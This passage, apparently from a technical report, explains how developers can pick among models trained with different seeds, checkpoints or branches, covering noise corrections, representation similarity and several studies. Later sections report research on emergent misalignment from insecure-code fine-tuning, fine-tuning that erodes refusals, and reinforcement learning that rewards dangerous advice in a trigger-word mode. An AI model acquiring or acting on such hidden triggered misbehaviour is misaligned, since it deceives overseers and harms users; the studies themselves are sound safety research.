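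Both patterns can easily arise with the bird classifiers described earlier. Pool A could be three networks that all rely on the background but misclassify different blurry photographs. The networks in pool B might rely on shape to different degrees, which makes no difference on the ordinary photographs as long as every bird in them sits in a tree.

To find out whether selection can help, a developer has to measure how much the candidates vary on the behaviour that matters. The most direct measure is the spread of their scores on the stress test, such as the standard deviation. Two models that pass opposite halves of the items have the same score, so the spread doesn't reflect the difference between them. That difference is irrelevant when choosing one model by its score, but it would be useful to a developer who wanted to combine the two models or who later found that one half of the items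 mattered more.

### Separating real differences from noise

Some of the spread in any pool comes from the measurement. Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a prompt once and fail it the next time. Suppose model A passes a prompt with probability a, and model B with probability b. One answer from each will disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two answers from A disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two from B with probability 2b(1 − b). A little algebra shows that:

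churn between the models = average churn within the models + (a − b)²

If a prompt has two possible answers, and model A gives the first with probability 0.9 and model B with probability 0.6, the models disagree 42 per cent of the time. But across repeated samples, A disagrees with itself 18 per cent of the time and B 48 per cent, which averages 33 per cent. Only the remaining 9 points reflect a difference between the models. Two exact copies of a model that gives each answer half the time would disagree half the time. A developer can correct for this randomness by drawing at least two answers per prompt from each model and subtracting the average rate at which the models disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other.

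The limited number of test items also adds noise. If two models get different results on a share d of the items, and their scores differ by Δ, the standard error of that gap over n items is √((d − Δ²) ÷ n). With 500 items, d = 0.20 and a gap of 4 points, the standard error is 2 points, so a different set of 500 items could easily halve the gap. For a whole pool, the choice of items adds about d ÷ (2n) to the variance of the scores, where d is now the average over all pairs. If the scores in this example have a standard deviation of 2 points, half of their variance is noise, and the real standard deviation is about 1.4 points.

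Noise distorts correlations between models too. A developer may want to know whether two candidates fail on the same prompts, and can correlate their failure rates prompt by prompt. With only a few answers per prompt, each rate is rough, which pulls the correlation towards zero and makes the pool look more varied than it is. (It also lowers the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between pretraining runs.) The psychologist Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904:

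corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the correlation a model's failure rates would have with those from a second, equally long measurement of the same model. To estimate it, the developer splits each prompt's answers into two halves and correlates the failure rates of the halves. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full measurement is 2h ÷ (1 + h). For example, if h is 0.5 for both models, each has a reliability of 0.67. If their failure rates correlate at 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.6 ÷ 0.67, or 0.9. The models therefore fail on nearly the same prompts, although the uncorrected figure made them seem only moderately similar. When reliability is low, the correction magnifies any error in the estimates and can give a figure above 1.

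Any of these measures needs a margin of error. Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap, which recalculates the measure on many new test sets, each drawn at random from the original with repeats allowed. Even with 400 items, the 95 per cent interval for κ was about 0.2 wide. They reanalysed a comparison of 52 vision models with people and found that every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. They suggest at least 1,000 items per model, with accuracy near 75 per cent and no higher than 90. A good model may make too few errors on an ordinary test to give a reliable κ, which is another reason to use a harder test.

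### What each source of randomness changes

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (September 2026) measured how much variety different parts of the seed produce. They trained pools of 100 networks under four conditions, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the data, only dropout (which switches off random neurons at each training step), or all three. They repeated this for five datasets and four batch sizes (the number of examples the network processes per step), for a total of 8,000 networks. Three datasets were tables of numbers, for which they used small networks with two hidden layers. The other two, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, were images, for which they used a 20-layer network.

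They then counted the models in each pool whose accuracy was within a tolerance of the best model's, with tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, and calculated the ambiguity of those models. On the tabular data, pools that varied only in starting weights usually had the fewest models within the tolerance, because their accuracies were more spread out. On ISOLET, a dataset of spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy at the smallest batch size was 1.6 points with different starting weights, 1.2 with different data orders and 0.9 with different dropout. The smaller sets from pools with different starting weights still had the highest ambiguity, which can't be due to their size because adding models can only raise ambiguity. Pools in which everything varied behaved much like those with different starting weights.

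The image results were less clear-cut. On CIFAR-10, accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points, but ambiguity reached about 50 per cent, meaning that at least two models with nearly the same score disagreed on about half of the images. On Fashion-MNIST, ambiguity usually stayed below 20 per cent. The source of randomness made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, and its effect on CIFAR-10 was uneven.

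Apicella and colleagues also checked how many models such a study needs by redrawing pools of various sizes and comparing the estimated share of models within the tolerance with the share in the full pool. The typical estimate was off by 14 percentage points with ten models and by 3 with fifty. They caution that 100 models may not be enough for other datasets or measures. The check did not cover ambiguity.

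The networks were small, and the paper was still awaiting peer review. The researchers measured ambiguity only on the ordinary test data, so the results don't show which pools would have offered a better choice on a stress test. They do suggest some caution about relying on fine-tuning seeds for variety, because runs that start from one pretrained model share almost all their starting weights. That makes them closer to the pools that varied only in data order, which had lower ambiguity on the tabular data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, in which shared starting weights cut churn from 8.0 to 5.7 per cent, is consistent with this.

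### Comparing internal representations

A developer may not know yet which behaviour to test. One alternative is to compare the networks' representations, the patterns of activity that the same inputs produce inside them. The most common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The developer records the activity of one layer in a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, does the same for the other network in a table Y, and subtracts each column's average. Then:

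CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two networks arrange the inputs in the same pattern, apart from rotation and overall scale, and near 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

The main advantage of centered kernel alignment (CKA) is that it needs no labels and no stress test. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), earlier work found that CKA could detect the similarity between matching layers of networks that differed only in their seed, while several other common measures could not. Representations are also logically linked to behaviour. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ in some layer, unless the final layer accounts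 for the whole difference.

CKA doesn't detect differences in how models weight the same features. The two toy bird classifiers both use s for shape and g for greenery, so the CKA between their features is 1. But they weight those features differently and give opposite answers for a bird in a street. If a developer makes a pool by retraining only the final layer, every pair of models in it has a CKA of 1 in every layer below that, however differently the models behave.

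A low CKA can be just as misleading. Suppose one network has a layer of 100 uncorrelated features of equal strength, and a second network has the same features but many copies of one of them. If the second network's next layer splits that feature's weight among the copies, the two networks give identical outputs, but their CKA falls towards 0.1 as the number of copies grows. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push CKA to zero, and proposes a version that removes this effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong, irrelevant noise can also reduce CKA between otherwise identical representations, to roughly √(k ÷ P), where k is the number of dimensions in the original activity and P is the number of inputs. With ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1. A developer who trained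 models to have a low CKA might end up with noisy copies of a single solution.

Measures based on the weights don't directly compare behaviour either. The convexity gap, for example, describes how the loss behaves between two models. A developer can check whether an internal measure such as CKA is useful by testing a few pairs of candidates to see whether those with lower CKA differ more in their stress-test results. If they do, CKA can help decide which of the remaining candidates to test first; otherwise, the developer has to run the stress test on all of them.

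## Checkpoints and late branches of one training run

Checkpoints require the least extra compute of any candidates because training produces them along the way. Most developers already save the weights to disk from time to time so that they can resume after a hardware fault. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so twenty checkpoints fit on a few hard drives.

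However, checkpoints from one run may all share the same faults, because each continues from the one before. The toy bird classifier described earlier is an extreme case. In one of its two runs, the weight on bird shape never rose above 0.25, which is too low for the model to recognise a bird in a street, so no checkpoint from that run can do so, however many the developer saves.

Selection also gains less when the candidates' scores are correlated. If each pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected best of ten falls from 1.54 standard deviations above the mean to 1.54 × √(1 − ρ), because whatever the candidates share raises or lowers all their scores together. At ρ = 0.9, the expected best of ten is only 0.49 standard deviations above the mean, less than the 0.56 expected from the better of two independent runs.

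### Checkpoints against independent runs

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) studied why averaging the outputs of networks trained from different starting weights gives better predictions. They trained image classifiers of three sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured the churn between pairs of models. Checkpoints of one run mostly agreed with each other, while the final models of runs with different starting weights disagreed much more.

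They then tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the networks' classes. They drew five models from each source and summed the Kullback–Leibler divergences described earlier to measure how far the models' probabilities were from the average of the five.

| Where the five models came from | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Runs with different starting weights | 0.384 |
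| Checkpoints of one run | 0.153 |
| Random steps away from one trained model | 0.155 |
| Random draws based on the weights late in one run (two methods) | 0.087 and 0.034 |

Independent runs differed from one another 2.5 times as much as checkpoints did, and checkpoints were no more varied than copies of one model with randomly altered weights. The networks were small. House numbers don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class, so the figures measure how much the models vary on unfamiliar inputs, but not whether any of them would be a better choice.

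Early checkpoints can look more varied than they are, because a less accurate model disagrees more with the final one. Fort and colleagues allowed for this with two reference curves. The lower curve gives the disagreement between a model and a copy of it with some answers changed at random, and the upper curve gives the disagreement between two models with unrelated errors. For a ten-class task in which the final model is 90 per cent accurate and a checkpoint is 85 per cent accurate, the curves give 5.6 and 23.3 per cent. If that checkpoint disagrees with the final model on 6 per cent of images, it is little more than a worse copy of it. Independent runs came closer to the upper curve than models made by altering a single trained network, but did not reach it.

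### Raising the learning rate again

A developer can try to get more varied models from one run by changing the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Most runs lower it towards the end so that the weights settle. In a cyclical schedule, the developer then raises it again to move the weights out of the region they had reached, and lowers it so that they settle somewhere else. Saving a checkpoint at the end of each cycle gives several finished models. Researchers call the set a snapshot ensemble when they average its predictions.

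Fort and colleagues tested a variant of this method that also adds random noise so that the saved models are more like random samples of good solutions. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier for 150 epochs (passes through the training data), in three cycles of 50. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, models from different cycles of one run varied a fair amount, but significantly less than models from independent runs. Fort and colleagues suggest that this was because the cycles shared starting weights.

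The schedule doesn't save much compute unless the cycles are short. Three cycles of 50 epochs take as much compute as three separate runs of 50 epochs, which can train in parallel. For a large language model, each cycle would have to be a small part of pretraining to be worthwhile.

### Twelve checkpoints from one run or from two

More recently, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied language models in *Trajectory Soup*, focusing on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on data for skills such as mathematics and coding. They averaged the weights of several checkpoints to get one better model rather than a pool to choose from. The method is still informative here because averaging works best when the models make different errors.

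Huang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Ling-3.0-Tiny, a model with 7.9 billion weights that uses 1.3 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). They started several branches from the same pretrained checkpoint and trained each on up to 600 billion tokens. The branches differed in data order, learning rate, batch size or optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). They kept a branch only if its training loss was within 1 per cent of the baseline's.

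One experiment compared two ways of choosing 12 checkpoints to average. The first took the 12 with the lowest validation loss from one branch, saved every 12.5 billion tokens. The second took the best six from each of two branches, saved every 25 billion tokens. Both methods chose from the same number of checkpoints. The two-branch average scored higher than the average from either branch alone at every training length tested. However, two branches use twice as many training tokens as one branch of the same length, so this experiment alone doesn't show that splitting a fixed amount of compute is better.

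Other experiments did hold the total number of tokens fixed. The table gives average scores over the test suites.

| | One branch, averaged | Several branches, same total tokens | Several full-length branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3.0-Tiny | 68.55 | 68.72 | 68.96 |
| The same models after fine-tuning | 61.11 | 61.39 | 61.52 |
| A smaller model (2 billion weights) | 49.55 | 49.64 | 50.07 |

The gains at the same total compute are consistent but small, from 0.09 to 0.28 points, and the source table gives no margins of error. For Ling-3.0-Tiny before fine-tuning, each figure also comes from whichever of several averaging methods scored best on that test suite, which tends to inflate it.

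Huang and colleagues explain the gains with a simple model of the loss. Averaging K checkpoints from each of N branches leaves an expected excess loss of about

B + V₁ ÷ (N·K) + V₂ ÷ N

B is the error that averaging can't remove. V₁ comes from how the weights fluctuate within a branch, and V₂ from what a branch fixes near its start and keeps. The formula assumes that fluctuations at different checkpoints are unrelated, which is the best case for using one branch. If V₁ and V₂ are both 1, the error is B + 1 ÷ 12 + 1, or B + 1.08, with 12 checkpoints from one branch, and B + 1 ÷ 12 + 1 ÷ 2, or B + 0.58, with six from each of two branches. More checkpoints from the same branch never reduce V₂. Likewise, a developer who selects among checkpoints of one run can't find a model that avoids a fault the run fixed at the start.

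Huang and colleagues estimated the main direction in which each of five branches moved through weight space and compared these directions in pairs. Pairs with more similar directions tended to gain less from averaging (correlation −0.80). Similarity takes little compute to measure, so a developer could use it to drop near-duplicate branches before testing. However, it predicts gains on ordinary benchmarks and may not predict differences on a stress test.

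### Picking a checkpoint from a fine-tuning run

Fine-tuning runs are short and take little compute, so developers often save many checkpoints and keep the one that does best. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested how well this works. They collected 1,038 checkpoints from 75 finished runs of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Each run had 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. The runs were mostly on mathematics, with some on common-sense questions, and used models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights.

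In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points higher than the worst, but chance alone can produce a similar range. If any two checkpoints got different results on 20 per cent of 500 questions (an invented but plausible share), each score would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, by the noise formula in the previous section. Ten checkpoints of equal ability would then typically span 4.3 points. With 1,319 questions, the number in one of the mathematics tests, they would span 2.7. Some of the 3.5 points must reflect real differences in ability, since the earliest checkpoints have had little training, but a developer gains nothing by avoiding those.

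Chang and colleagues tested three rules for choosing a checkpoint against keeping the last one. The usual rule picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the reference answers. The second has each checkpoint answer the validation questions and picks the most accurate one. The third doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It finds the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint that gives those answers most often.

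Validation loss was the worst of the three rules for choosing a checkpoint. In the 75 runs, the checkpoint it chose scored 0.76 points below the final checkpoint on new questions. The other two rules clearly beat validation loss but did not clearly beat the final checkpoint. The next table covers 81 runs, including six that used a different learning-rate schedule.

| Rule | Gain over lowest validation loss | Gain over final checkpoint (95% interval) |
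|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on validation questions | +0.74 | −0.01 (−0.27 to +0.24) |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints | +0.90 | +0.14 (−0.05 to +0.32) |

More validation questions helped a little. In 60 of the mathematics runs, increasing the number from 32 to just over 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by about 0.3 points under both of these rules. But with the larger set, choosing by accuracy beat the final checkpoint in 9 of 19 combinations of model and task and did worse in the other 10. Chang and colleagues then trained 12 new runs on common-sense questions, with the procedure fixed in advance. They again found clear gains over choosing by validation loss, but no gain over the final checkpoint that they could distinguish from zero.

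They also measured how much using the same questions to choose and judge a checkpoint inflates its score. They split the test questions at random into two halves, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and scored it on both. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 on the other half. The difference, which they call same-item optimism, accounts for almost all of the apparent gain. They averaged over 200 random splits per run, so an unlucky split can't explain the difference.

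A developer who picks a candidate with a stress test needs a second set of items to find out how good that candidate really is. This applies to any pool, but it matters more for checkpoints because the real differences between them are often small compared with the noise.

### Stopping before a fault appears

Checkpoints are more useful when a behaviour changes steadily during training, so that some checkpoints come before the change and others after it. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task with harmful content, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for when this happens during training.

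Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and trained a twin of each on secure code. Each run lasted about 40 steps. At each checkpoint they measured how well the model had learned to write insecure code, and had it complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for harmfulness. They then looked for the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly more misaligned than its twin.

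Seven of the runs became misaligned. The last column of the next table gives how much of the insecure-code skill the model had learned by the last checkpoint before it became misaligned.

| Model | Last safe step (of 40) | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
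| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the model had learned 93 per cent of the task before misalignment appeared, and in five of the seven runs it had learned at least 90 per cent. By this measure, in the last 32 steps of the DeepSeek-V3.1 runs the model gained almost no skill and developed all of its misalignment. Keeping the final checkpoint worked as well as any other rule in Chang and colleagues' experiments, but it would have been the wrong choice here.

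A checkpoint that is "safe" in this sense can still have a weaker form of the fault, because a real difference may not reach statistical significance with only 720 completions per score. Schreiber and Goldstein also tried prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. On these, the early DeepSeek-V3.1 checkpoint did about as well as its secure-code counterpart, but the early Qwen3-235B checkpoint behaved like the fully trained, misaligned model.

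Early stopping also fails when the fault is too close to the task. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, where learning the task already teaches much of the behaviour that the sentence test detects. All 12 models became misaligned on that test, on average after 38.6 per cent of the task, and no checkpoint had both learned 90 per cent of the task and remained aligned.

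Other faults can appear at different points in training. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, 13 of the insecure-code runs got worse. In 11 of them, an earlier checkpoint avoided the decline and had still learned 99 per cent of the task on average. In the other two, the decline began when the model had learned 5.9 per cent of the task in one run and none of it in the other. Only 5 of the 15 runs with either fault had both, so a developer who checks checkpoints for only one can easily miss the other.

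Companies that fine-tune a model through another company's service often can't get checkpoints. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of the default, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

### Why held-out performance can't settle the choice

Schreiber and Goldstein could find the safe checkpoints because they knew what to test for. In domain generalisation, a model trains on data from several settings, such as photographs and sketches, and has to work in a new one. The developer has to choose a checkpoint using only data from the training settings. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer who doesn't know what to test for has no guarantee of choosing well.

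If two checkpoints, A and B, give different answers to some input x, no selection rule is certain to pick the most accurate checkpoint in every possible new setting. The proof uses two settings that each contain only x. A's answer is correct in the first and B's is correct in the second, so no checkpoint is right in both. The data from the training settings are the same in either case, so the rule makes the same choice in both and must be wrong in one. A rule that picks at random has the same odds in both settings, so it can't be certain to pick a correct checkpoint in both.

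The proposition applies equally to models from separate runs. It allows for new settings in which the correct labels are arbitrary, a case most developers don't need to worry about. If the new setting resembles the training settings in a known way, or the developer has even a few labelled examples from it, the developer can choose a model much better than by guessing.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much held-out accuracy helps in practice. They took 540 training runs on three image datasets, with 51 checkpoints each, and kept the checkpoints within half a point of their run's best accuracy on the training settings, about four per run. Among these, accuracy on the training settings hardly predicted accuracy in the new setting. The average rank correlations on the three datasets were −0.05, 0.14 and 0.07, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

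They then ranked the near-best checkpoints by how reliable their probabilities were on the training settings. On the two datasets not used to develop the method, the probabilities in the new setting improved slightly. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average, but the interval included zero. In 14 per cent of all 540 runs, the method picked a checkpoint at least one point less accurate in the new setting than the ordinary choice.

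The experiment also shows why a developer should discard weak candidates before running a stress test. When Liu and colleagues dropped the accuracy requirement and chose only by one measure of calibration, they selected the checkpoint from step 0 in 94 per cent of runs on one dataset. That checkpoint had not yet learned the task, so its confidence was low and matched its accuracy, which averaged about 3 per cent.

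### Branching from a late checkpoint

A developer who wants more variety than checkpoints offer, but can't afford a second pretraining run, can go back to a late checkpoint and train from there again with a new data order or different data. This requires saving the optimiser's internal state as well as the weights, which typically triples the size of the checkpoint. The shared part of pretraining is paid for once. If each branch repeats a share r of pretraining, a pool of N candidates that includes the original run costs

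P + (N − 1)·r·P + N(F + E)

With the earlier values of P = 100, F = 2, E = 1 and N = 20, branches that repeat the last 1 per cent of pretraining take 179 units of compute in total, compared with 160 for fine-tuning seeds and 2,060 for full retraining. Repeating the last 10 per cent takes 350 units, and repeating the second half takes 1,110. For a pretraining run that costs $370 million, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, each 1 per cent branch would cost $3.7 million before fine-tuning and testing.

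A branch of a small model costs very little. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training a model with a billion weights on 500 million tokens takes 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. That costs about $7 by Denain and Wu's formula, with the same utilisation and rent as before. A full 600-billion-token branch of Ling-3.0-Tiny would cost about $10,500 on the same assumptions.

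Such short branches can still change how a model behaves later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes branches of OLMo-2-1B, a small open language model, from a checkpoint at about 49 billion tokens. Each branch trained on a different set of 500 million tokens, including web text filtered in two different ways. This was about 1 per cent of the training up to that point. All branches then went through identical post-training. The researchers repeated it with three seeds for the main branches to separate the effect of the branch from that of the seed.

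The researchers studied behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, which supervised fine-tuning instils and later post-training can erode. A branch can end up refusing more often either because it refused more after supervised fine-tuning or because it lost less of the behaviour afterwards. The researchers separated these two effects and report that the last stretch of pretraining influences both. Two branches that look alike after supervised fine-tuning can therefore differ later, and a developer who tests them too early may discard a useful candidate.

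*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding synthetic text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems at different points in a base model's training. Some variants started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the baseline and got the extra text in the last 9 per cent of training or only in the last 1 per cent. Before post-training, these late additions changed the model's rate of misaligned answers the most, with text about good behaviour lowering it and text about bad behaviour raising it.

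The branches in both experiments trained on different data, so the results don't show that a new seed alone would have a similar effect. A new seed would probably have a weaker one, because Fort and colleagues found that data order produces less variety than starting weights do, and that its effect grows with the learning rate, which is usually low late in pretraining. Branches that share most of their training also tend to stay linearly connected, meaning that the loss does not rise along the straight line between their weights. Huang and colleagues' gains from averaging their branches are consistent with this. A developer who wants branches to differ would do better to change the data or the learning rate as well as the seed.

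Testing the existing checkpoints can help decide where to branch. If a stress test finds a fault in the final model but not in a checkpoint from 90 per cent of the way through pretraining, branches from that checkpoint have some chance of avoiding it. If the fault is already there at the halfway point, a branch started in the last 1 per cent of pretraining already has it and has little training left to lose it.

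## Fine-tuning runs with different seeds

Fine-tuning runs with different seeds start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the order of the fine-tuning examples and the starting values of any weights the developer adds. A classifier built on BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, adds a final layer of about 2,300 weights to roughly 110 million pretrained ones.

Chat models usually need no new output layer, but developers often fine-tune them with LoRA. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them, the product of two narrow matrices. The seed sets the starting values of one matrix and the other starts at zero, so every run begins with the same behaviour.

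### One hundred runs and the HANS test

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model labels whether the hypothesis follows from the premise ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). Fine-tuning changed all the weights, and the runs differed only in the final layer's starting values and the order of the training examples.

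On 9,815 new MNLI pairs, the 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two models gave different answers on 6.9 per cent of the pairs. By the noise formula described earlier, the scores of 100 equally good models that disagreed this often would span up to about 0.9 points, so most of the 1.2-point range could be noise. The models also shared most of their mistakes, and all 100 got the same 526 pairs wrong.

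McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which checks for three shortcuts that a model can learn from MNLI. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. It fails on a pair such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". HANS treats "contradiction" and "neutral" as one answer, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 models on the five kinds of sentence where this shortcut fails.

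| Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
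| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

HANS has 1,000 pairs of each kind, so the choice of test items changes a score by only a point or two. The differences between seeds are too large to come from that choice, and they do not show up in MNLI accuracy.

But all 100 models failed on the passive sentences in the last row, and on sentences where the other two shortcuts fail, the best scores were only 14 and 24 per cent. Choosing among these runs could partly avoid one fault but would hardly help with the others.

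Even for the fault that varied between runs, good runs were rare. Across the five kinds of sentence, the models averaged 28 per cent with a standard deviation of 12, and the best scored 55. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about three runs in a hundred do better than guessing, so a developer needs nearly 90 runs for a 95 per cent chance of getting one that does. That many runs is feasible with BERT, but the selected model would still do poorly on these sentences.

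McCoy and colleagues' explanation amounts to underspecification. They expected that repeating the pretraining too would produce even more variety. They published all 100 models, so other researchers can check whether the models form clusters.

### Lucky seeds and better models

A developer might also hope to find a seed with better ordinary accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested whether a seed's advantage carries over to new data. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether they mean the same thing. With the smaller model, BERT-base, the 15 per cent of seeds that scored highest on validation data beat the average on test data by only 0.09 points.

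To separate real differences from luck, Jordan calculates how much scores would vary if runs made their errors independently, then subtracts that variation. This amounts to the noise correction described earlier.

| Model | Standard deviation of test scores | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Real differences between seeds thus make up about 7 per cent of the variance in scores for BERT-base and 86 per cent for BERT-large. If scores are normally distributed and a developer picks the best of ten seeds on a test of this size, the expected real gain is less than 0.1 points for BERT-base and about 3 points for BERT-large.

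Seeds also mattered more on shifted data when Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers from scratch on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The classifiers' real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation images and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object. All the starting weights differed between these runs, so the figures don't apply directly to fine-tuning, but they show the same contrast as the HANS results.

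### What changes in newer language models

More recent experiments cover larger models and more kinds of behaviour. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek. One was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks and so uses about 4 billion of its 36 billion weights per token. They fine-tuned it with LoRA three times, changing only the seed, and tested each version on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. The models always picked the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

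| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

Two runs scored nearly the same, and the third scored almost 8 points lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe this as roughly one run in three going wrong, but one failure in three runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. Their estimate of the standard deviation, 4.4 points, has a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

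The low score may reflect a change in which answer the model favours rather than a loss of reasoning ability. The logic questions have three possible answers: true, false and unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that one change of seed cut the share of true statements a model recognised from 84.7 to 17.3 per cent, because the model had shifted towards answering "unknown". The shares for the other two answers did not change. The logic score averages the three shares, so this shift alone lowers it by about 22 points.

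Other traits varied little between the three versions. All three reasoned in Greek, although the original model never did, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The Greek result is weaker evidence of consistency across seeds than the length result, because all three runs were at the maximum and none could have scored higher. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also leave open whether the mixture-of-experts design makes a model more sensitive to the seed.

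A collapse like seed 43's is easy to catch because it shows up on an ordinary test. If a third of runs really did collapse, the chance of two runs both collapsing would be one in nine.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's safety, even when the training examples are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then measured the share of 440 harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

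In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. The seed was probably not the only cause. Random sampling of words alone could give the score a standard deviation of up to 2 points, in which case five measurements of one unchanged model could typically span 4 or 5 points. The 9-point gap was also the widest of many comparisons, so it is best read as an upper estimate of the seed's effect.

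The direction of the change didn't depend on the seed. Fine-tuning made both open models more harmful on average with both datasets. The content of the data had a much larger effect than the seed. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on answers it had written itself instead of the human-written ones, its harmfulness rose far less. A developer in this position would gain more from changing the data than from trying more seeds.

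They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service. The fine-tuned versions were safer than the original on average, possibly because OpenAI adds its own safeguards, but their scores varied widely between seeds. One run on Dolly cost $37.95, so twenty seeds would cost about $760.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness, because the model trains on its own randomly sampled answers. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion weights, could learn bad behaviour in one setting without carrying it into others. Before post-training, they trained the model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, marked by an invented word. They then rewarded the model for giving dangerous advice in that mode.

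Fine-tuning runs of the same model with different seeds began to misbehave several hundred training steps apart, and some never did within the 2,000 steps, so the average over seeds doesn't describe any single run well.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model happens to produce. Each step used 64 answers. If one answer in 50,000 were dangerous enough to earn the reward (an invented rate), the first such answer would appear after about 780 steps on average, but a quarter of runs would produce one within 225 steps, and about 8 per cent would still have none after 2,000. The actual reward had several grades, so learning was probably less abrupt than this.

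The seed also affected whether the bad behaviour spread outside the special mode. With documents that combined three kinds of misbehaviour, the models from every seed almost never misbehaved on ordinary prompts. The behaviour spread for at least one seed with each narrower set of documents, and also with inoculation prompting, a simpler method that tells the model during training that it is supposed to misbehave.

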